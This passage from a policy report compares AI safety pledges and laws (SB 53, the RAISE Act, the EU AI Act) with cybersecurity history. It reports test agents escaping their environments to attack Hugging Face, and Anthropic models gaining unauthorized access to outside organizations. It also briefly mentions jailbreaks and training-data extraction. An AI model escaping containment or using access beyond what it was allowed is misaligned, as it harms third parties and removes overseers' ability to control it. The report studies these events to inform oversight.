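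The Hugging Face breach drew more scrutiny. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, about a month after the breach was disclosed. The public could then compare an outside account with OpenAI's own.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

Staff can also provide information about a company's failures, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain their position is. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An OpenAI spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

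The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

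OpenAI replied on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust but didn't say what information they had shared.

Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still apply it more harshly to people who cause it trouble. To tell whether that happened, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages and how the company treated similar cases.

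The dispute can make other employees more guarded regardless of who is right. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed has good reason to say little, and an embedded evaluator needs employees to explain what isn't in the documents. OpenAI's November program includes rules for these conversations, which could help if staff trust them. METR is one of the four groups in that program, so the dispute did not end its work with the company.

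### Why a 90-day deadline is harder to set

Researchers who give a software vendor a deadline assume it can write a patch. OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word forever, but the model would still have memorized training data that a different prompt might extract. Nasr and colleagues distinguished stopping one attack from fixing the flaw behind it. To fix the flaw, the company may have to retrain the model, which can take months and introduce new problems, or withdraw it from customers who depend on it. If the company has released the model's weights, it can't recall copies people have downloaded.

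Publishing an AI failure can also do wider and longer-lasting damage than publishing a software flaw. The details of an SQL injection flaw endanger one product's customers until they install the patch. A jailbreak that gets instructions for a weapon out of one model may work on several others, and the instructions remain dangerous after every company has blocked the prompt. The finder can publish a warning and keep the method secret, but then other researchers can't check the claim.

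An embedded evaluator also can't simply set a 90-day deadline and then publish, as Project Zero can. Project Zero finds flaws without the vendor's help and owes the vendor nothing. An embedded evaluator sees internal evidence only because the company allows it to, under a contract that controls what it can publish.

Several shorter deadlines might work better than one long one. The company could tell victims within days and publicly name the affected model soon afterward without describing the method, much as Project Zero does for software. It could then have a fixed time to say whether it will filter, retrain or withdraw the model. A developer can meet that deadline even if the repair takes a year, and outsiders can see if the developer misses it. Technical details could wait until an independent group judged them safe to publish, which might never happen for some weapons-related methods.

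## Which laws now make AI safety commitments binding?

California and the EU can now fine large AI developers over safety practices that used to be voluntary, and New York will be able to from January 1, 2027. California's law requires a company to follow the safety framework it wrote, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide revenue, but lawyers dispute whether its rules cover models still in testing, and such models caused some of the worst incidents of 2026. Neither California nor the EU seems to have fined anyone under these rules yet. The US government has taken the most forceful action so far, using export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days.

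### California: write your own rules, then follow them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

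These large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. But the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

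SB 53 also lets a company change its own safety rules without the state's approval, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

The law is stricter about timing, requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than it releases the model. Delays like those with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in 2025 could now violate it. A company might still call a release experimental, because the law exempts models given to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, but that would be hard to argue for a model that anyone can use.

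SB 53 also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but they probably wouldn't have revealed the Medicare breach any sooner. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When an incident does count, the developer reports it to the state, and the law doesn't require anyone to tell the victim.

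The protection for employees is similarly limited. It covers safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Reports to outside evaluators such as METR aren't covered, so it probably wouldn't help someone dismissed for how he communicated with METR, as Korbak says he was.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed independent audits, according to a committee of the California State Assembly. The studies of Responsible Care give some reason to doubt that audits of paperwork would have achieved much, but without audits the state depends on what companies report, whistleblowers disclose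 and outsiders notice.

### OpenAI and the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 more than once. In February 2026 it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without extra safeguards against cyberattacks that it thought OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model couldn't. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI wrote the framework itself, so a company can apparently defend itself under SB 53 by pointing to vague wording in its own rules.

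The second accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law, and said in it that it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

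OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a public summary of the assessments made under the framework. The Midas Project therefore seems to have the better argument, though no court has ruled on it.

Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for these fines, and he doesn't seem to have done so over the missing tiers. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that his office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires could help with harder cases, but anyone can check online whether a company has published a tier.

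### New York adds a regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply to much the same companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

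Amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, companies will write their own frameworks, but they will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

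The biggest difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write further rules. If companies respond to the law with vague frameworks, the office may be able to require more detail without new legislation. How it uses that power could matter more than the size of the fine.

### The EU sets the duties itself

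The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly rather than building on a company's own framework. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test the models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the company's revenue.

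Most of the documents that the EU's AI Act requires go to regulators. The public gets a summary of the content used to train each model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Unlike SB 53, the act doesn't require a public safety report with every release.

A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Unlike the CISA pledge, the code accompanies binding requirements, and a company that doesn't sign must still meet them and show how it does so.

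Signers still choose many of their own thresholds, but the AI Office can decide that those thresholds aren't good enough. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require the company to reduce a risk, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes. It can also appoint independent experts for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company can also be fined for withholding information or giving a misleading answer, even if its models are safe.

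| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Much the same | A summary of training content |
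| Who writes the safety standard | The company | The company, but the regulator can add rules | The act sets the duties; the company works out the details, often under the code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | European Commission |
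| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The act has already led at least one company to announce a product change. Anthropic said future Claude models would put a hidden watermark in their text to comply with it, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). That rule covers the labeling of AI-generated content, and a regulator can check compliance with it far more easily than whether a company has reduced a systemic risk.

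### Does the EU law cover a model in testing?

The Commission quickly used its new powers to send questions to more than 30 developers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. It also asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found those documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Under a voluntary arrangement, the office could only have asked again, but now a company that doesn't answer properly risks a fine.

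On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they might begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a strong defense. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that they could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

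The text of the act gives each side an argument. The duty to reduce systemic risk includes risks that may come from a model's "development", which favors the Commission. But a company might reply that it has no such duty for an experimental model that it never sells. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Agents that break into another company's computers are operating in the real world, although the phrase's drafters probably had planned trials in mind.

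If the companies' defense succeeds, the act will be weakest before release, which is a dangerous stage because developers often test experimental models without the safeguards they add later. SB 53 explicitly covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, but its fines are far smaller than the act's.

The Commission also has limited capacity for a long dispute. The Next Web reported that the unit enforcing these rules had 36 people when its powers began. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. That threat could make officials more cautious about fining another American company.

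### What is the threat of a fine worth?

A company deciding whether to break a rule can compare what it would save with the *expected penalty*, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught and fined. Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue has a 10% chance of paying the maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | $100,000 |
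| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | $150 million |

The company earns $1 million in revenue about every ten minutes. If a proper safety test would delay a release and cost the company $20 million in profit, the SB 53 fine wouldn't deter it from skipping the test, even if it were certain to be caught. Under the EU's maximum fine, skipping the test would be profitable only if the chance of being fined were below about 1.3%.

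SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so releasing three models without any of the four promised risk tiers might count as three violations or twelve. For twelve, the maximum penalty would still be only $12 million, or 0.024% of the company's revenue.

Assuming the same 10% chance of a penalty under every law is also unrealistic. A penalty is probably more likely in California, where anyone can notice a missing document, than in the EU, where the Commission has a small staff and might lose the argument about research. But even if California were certain to impose its maximum and the EU had only a 1% chance of doing so, the expected penalty would be $1 million in California and $15 million in the EU. The EU would probably fine a first offender much less than the maximum, which would narrow the gap.

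Besides a fine, a company may lose customers or have trouble recruiting safety staff after a public finding that it ignored its own framework. For now, SB 53 probably depends more on that embarrassment than on its fines. It improves on a pledge mainly by requiring companies to publish specific documents at specific times, so that outsiders can tell when one is missing.

### Washington's "voluntary framework"

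Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. That seems fair, because a company that has seen a rival forced to withdraw its best models will want the government's approval before a release,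 even if no law requires it.

Losing access to the market can cost a company much more than a fine under SB 53. The illustrative company above would take in about $2.6 billion in 19 days. If the withdrawn models brought in half of that, the company would lose $1.3 billion, nearly as much as the EU's maximum fine, and the loss would be immediate rather than after years of legal argument.

But this power doesn't make any particular safety commitment binding, because the government hasn't published a standard for models to meet. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without that information, a developer can't be sure what to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether officials judge every company by the same standard. The federal government has shown that it can impose a severe penalty without publishing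 the duties, unlike California, which has published clear duties but attached a weak penalty to them.

### Suits over safety statements

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested experimental models in secure environments and monitored them closely. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

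These allegations are specific enough for a court to examine whether a testing environment was secure and whether anyone was watching it. The statements at issue may therefore be harder to dismiss as puffery than the general praise in the SolarWinds case. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Even if that is true, OpenAI's statements could still be misleading.

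The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law rather than SB 53. One likely reason is that penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can be large. The law has long capped them at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The public-nuisance claim could also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models, even if the company's statements were true.

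The investigation has produced information that voluntary disclosure did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had published only 19 cases of misbehavior by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that the published cases were only a selection. Legal powers didn't get Bonta everything he wanted, though. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

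Other states have focused on ChatGPT's users. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for young users. These states can identify people who were hurt, which is much harder in a case about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

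On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, and that they cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

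The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs like the nonprofits, but not Bonta, to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to. The nonprofits' use of executives' warnings could also make companies less frank about risks.

### What the next Congress might do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

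Anthropic has drafted a bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The court requirement would protect companies from a sudden withdrawal like the one Anthropic suffered in June. But it would also make the government prove a danger that, as METR's reviews showed, even experts with inside access struggle to measure.

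The draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Congress's decision on this point will determine how long SB 53 and the RAISE Act last. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review.

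OpenAI has also published a blueprint for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warns that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods and qualified assessors that don't exist yet. If Congress overrode state laws as soon as it passed such a plan, developers could spend several years under neither the state nor the federal system. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal evaluations had begun.

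## Which software results carry over to frontier AI, and which enforcement gaps recur?

Software findings apply best to frontier AI for duties to publish something by a set date, because outsiders can check compliance as easily for an AI company as for a device maker. They apply least well to duties to keep a model safe, because there is no agreed way to measure safety and a model can do harm before it goes on sale. The design flaws of the CISA pledge have also reappeared in AI pledges, including the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

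### What each measure needs in order to work

| Measure | What it needed in software | Does frontier AI meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A promise specific enough for outsiders to check | Yes for publishing a safety framework; no for keeping risk tolerable |
| Peer learning | Companies that can share methods without losing business | Mostly, though they can copy loopholes too |
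| Buyer pressure | Buyers who can judge security, suffer when it fails and refuse to buy | Only for risks to the buyer |
| Disclosure deadline | A finder who needs no permission, and a flaw the vendor can fix in time | Partly for released models; no for internal ones |
| Purchasing rule | A large buyer that wants safety and checks for it | Not reliably |
| Condition of sale | A duty that an inspector can check, in a market the company needs | Yes for documents; doubtful before release |
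| Liability | A victim who can trace the loss, and a company that can pay for it | Sometimes for injuries to individuals; no for a catastrophe |

Companies have acted on public promises when outsiders could see whether they delivered. Six AI companies, for example, published safety frameworks in the days before the Seoul deadline. But a company can meet a deadline with a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks and found a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best company's score on each criterion would reach 54%, so the typical company could triple its score by copying promises its rivals had already made.

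Conditions for peer learning are better in AI than in most of the software industry, because there are few leading developers and they already have a place to meet, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the White House commitments of July 2023. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* suggested that the government's endorsement might ease worries that antitrust law limits cooperation on safety.

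Loopholes can spread the same way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 frameworks took rivals' models into account when judging a company's own risk. This could let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival's were weaker. Anthropic adopted a broad clause of this kind in October 2024, long before it dropped its promise to pause, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI followed in 2025. The companies may have copied each other or responded separately to the same competition.

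Buyers are a less promising source of pressure on AI developers. Nearly all makers of connected devices for businesses have a disclosure policy, probably because corporate customers ask about security. Those customers can also ask an AI developer how it protects their data, but they have much less reason to ask whether its model could help someone build a weapon, because the weapon would mostly harm other people.

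A powerful buyer can even press a developer to remove safety limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Purchasing rules improve safety only if the buyer wants more safety than the seller would otherwise provide.

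A disclosure deadline requires a channel for reporting flaws, and many AI companies don't have one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no such channel and that only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Most of those vendors are not frontier developers. Frontier developers generally have a channel but restrict what they accept. Deadlines should work for ordinary security holes in AI products and for dangerous prompts that a filter can block, but they are poorly suited to flaws that only retraining can fix.

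Liability might work better in AI than in software for some individual harms. US courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses from bad code, but that limit doesn't stop a family from suing over a death they blame on a chatbot.

Liability fails for the largest harms because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $20 billion a year would be well worth the money for society, but the developer would spend more on it than it could expect to save.

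### A few companies are easier to inspect

Six METR staff work inside Anthropic. Putting a team of that size at each of the accord's six signers would take 36 people, while doing the same for the 267 signers of the CISA pledge would take about 1,600. In a small industry, it is also easier to notice who hasn't reported and easier for companies to agree on common rules. The US nuclear operators, whose self-policing seems to have worked, were a small group too.

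But it is harder to learn whether a pledge works when there are so few companies. Researchers could use CVE records to compare software vendors that signed a pledge with those that didn't, but this method requires many similar companies that did not sign. Nearly every leading American AI developer has signed at least one safety pledge, and in a group of six, one unusual company could determine the result. Researchers can still check whether each company did what it promised by the date it gave, but not whether it would have done the same without the pledge.

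Concentration also makes each failure more serious. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out that most companies rely on models from a few developers, so a malfunction in one model could affect many companies at once. The CrowdStrike outage spread in much the same way.

### Harm before release, with nothing to count

Software vendors also test unfinished products, but AI models have broken into other companies on their own, which an unfinished file-transfer program doesn't do. In PostQuantum's *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes*, security consultant Marin Ivezic describes the timing of three such incidents at Anthropic. The earliest dates from April 2026, but Anthropic found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted it to search its records. Anthropic then told the affected organizations within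 three days and the public within six.

A reporting deadline would have made little difference. Such deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident, and Anthropic reported sooner than the 15 days California allows; its failure was in detecting the incident. Ivezic therefore wants continuous monitoring of tests and automatic shutoffs as well as reporting deadlines. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would require neither.

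Victims may also depend on AI developers for the tools to investigate. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers and worked through about 17,600 of the attackers' actions in hours. MOVEit's customers didn't depend on Progress Software to examine their own logs.

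Two experts can usually agree on whether a product contains a particular flaw and whether a patch removes it, even though CVE counts are an imperfect measure of security. No comparable record exists for a model that might deceive its developer. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that regulators can write much of the detailed rules on software vulnerabilities, where good practice is better established, but may need to leave more of the detail on AI-specific vulnerabilities to standards bodies and the companies. The companies would then help write the tests they have to pass.

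This objection doesn't apply to all of AI safety. Protecting model weights from theft is largely ordinary computer security, so a regulator could borrow existing rules for it now.

The risk of rare disasters is also hard to measure. CISA adds enough exploited flaws to its catalog each year to show which types of error cause the most trouble. No such list exists for AI catastrophes, and a company's clean record is weak evidence of safety. A company with a 1% chance of disaster each year would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

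Software security has improved partly because people studied thousands of failures. If an AI failure could be irreversible, regulators and companies have to learn from near misses instead, which makes prompt reporting of incidents like the escapes from test environments more valuable in AI than in software.

### When rivals don't wait

A software vendor can usually keep selling its product while it writes a patch, but an AI developer that delays training may fall behind, and its rivals may be less careful. This risk is the main argument for letting safeguards depend on what competitors do.

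Williams and colleagues explain that before a company could safely use that argument, it would need to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies often can't see enough of each other's models to judge the first two conditions. The third condition fails for any harm that grows with the number of users, such as bad health advice.

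Standards can also erode gradually. If each company in turn allows itself 10% more risk than its riskiest rival, the risk nearly doubles after seven steps (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Williams and colleagues note that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety by pointing to a competitor that had caused more deaths.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally by July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and chose several reviewers who share its concerns.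 But the companies' policy changes are public, so readers don't have to rely on the reviewers' judgment.

Anthropic's decision that November to delay training shows that a company will sometimes wait even when its competitors do not. Still, competition makes the case for binding rules stronger in AI than in software. A law that makes every developer in a market wait removes much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, at least among companies the law can reach.

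### Is cybersecurity a model or a warning?

Writers who compare cybersecurity with frontier AI disagree about what to learn from the history of cybersecurity. Schwarcz and Wolff treat it as a warning about liability. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would improve security by charging careful companies less, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. But insurers had little data, attackers kept changing their methods, and insurers couldn't tell from questionnaires whether a company had set up its protections properly. Most insurers ended up basing prices on revenue and industry, so improving security did little to lower a company's premium.

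Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same in AI and want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests in advance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues more hopefully that insurance can reward good practice with lower premiums "when it works well". The cyber record supports Schwarcz and Wolff, although the shift to chip cards showed that changing who bears losses can alter behavior when the remedy is simple.

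Ivezic is more positive about the institutions that cybersecurity eventually built, including shared rules for disclosure, outside testing and laws that require companies to report breaches. He concedes that they often fail, but thinks they mattered because the vendor's judgment was "no longer the only judgment that counted". He also draws on the payment card industry, which tightened its supervision of security assessors after companies that had passed assessments still suffered major breaches. PostQuantum notes that no body supervises AI evaluators in this way.

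In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025) cite cybersecurity as proof that regulation can help innovation. Tews (2026) argues in *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* that industry must lead, and points to Anthropic's decision to let its Project Glasswing partners share what they learn about AI-related threats. Mueller and Yoo (2026) look more broadly at earlier digital technologies in *Taking Standards Seriously* and defend voluntary standards, developed openly by many parties, as the best "second-best" option when ideal regulation is out of reach.

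These positions are partly compatible. Industry experts may well be best placed to write a technical standard, and threat-sharing can start without a law. But someone still has to check whether a company follows the standard, and the record in software security gives little reason to leave that check to the company itself.

### Six gaps in both fields

| Gap | Software | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
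| Vague duties | CISA asked for "measurable progress" without an amount | Seoul signers each decided which risks were intolerable |
| Self-chosen evidence | Signers of the CISA pledge could decide how to demonstrate each goal | OpenAI chose which 19 cases of agent misbehavior to publish |
| No independent checker | CISA did not verify what signers reported | Nobody outside the companies had the job of checking the Seoul promises |
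| No cost for silence | CISA only "encouraged" signers without progress to explain themselves | Mistral AI and Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline without a penalty |
| Promises the company can rewrite | A signer could write its own plan for most of its products, with no rule against changing it | Anthropic replaced its promise to pause |
| Dependence on one agency | CISA's program lost all three of its lead advisers within months | Oversight of the White House accord rests with one presidential task force |

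The fifth gap is wider in AI. CISA wrote the seven goals, so a vendor could change its plans but not the pledge. An AI company writes its own safety framework and can change any of it. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* pointed out that the Seoul commitments state that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future".

These gaps reinforce one another. If a duty is vague, an outside checker has nothing definite to check, and if the company picks the evidence, the checker sees only its successes. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI models while they are in use, rated industry self-regulation the weakest of four approaches. Several of the technical measures it considered would let a company certify facts about its systems, but such certificates mean little unless someone independent vouches for them.

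The White House accord shows how a pledge can close one enforcement gap and leave the others open. The September text had no dates. In December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" to have independent board members review compliance by then. Anyone can check whether a company has announced its plan, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the promises are still voluntary.

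The task force's leaders warned AI companies in October that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate fixes. However, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has 120 days from October 15, until around February 12, to decide how the government should handle the technology. That is less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. If the task force then disbands or loses the president's interest, the accord could end up like the CISA pledge, with nobody to follow up on the reports companies owe.

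Presidents can also reverse each other's policies. Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The Trump administration also dropped the plan to check software suppliers' attestations before the checks began.

### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters regard pledges as an early stage of regulation. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a cycle in which companies work out how to keep a promise, the methods that work become standard practice, and legislators then require them. Courts can act before legislators do by treating standard practice as the level of care a reasonable company would take. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force for this reason.

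There is good evidence that pledges shape the content of later laws. GovAI describes companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In software, the UK's device law covers the three subjects that the country's earlier voluntary code put first.

Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* warns that, in the meantime, self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by giving "the appearance of accountability without its substance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors wouldn't tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Anthropic's 2026 revision partly supports this prediction, but the company's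 later delay suggests that investors are more tolerant than Hermle and Leicht expected.

Britain and Australia each took about five and a half years to get from a voluntary device security code to enforceable rules. Either might have legislated sooner without a code, but the dates don't show whether pledges cause delay. The codes were useful as experiments because both governments were prepared to act on the results. They checked how many companies followed the code, found the results poor and used them to justify a law.

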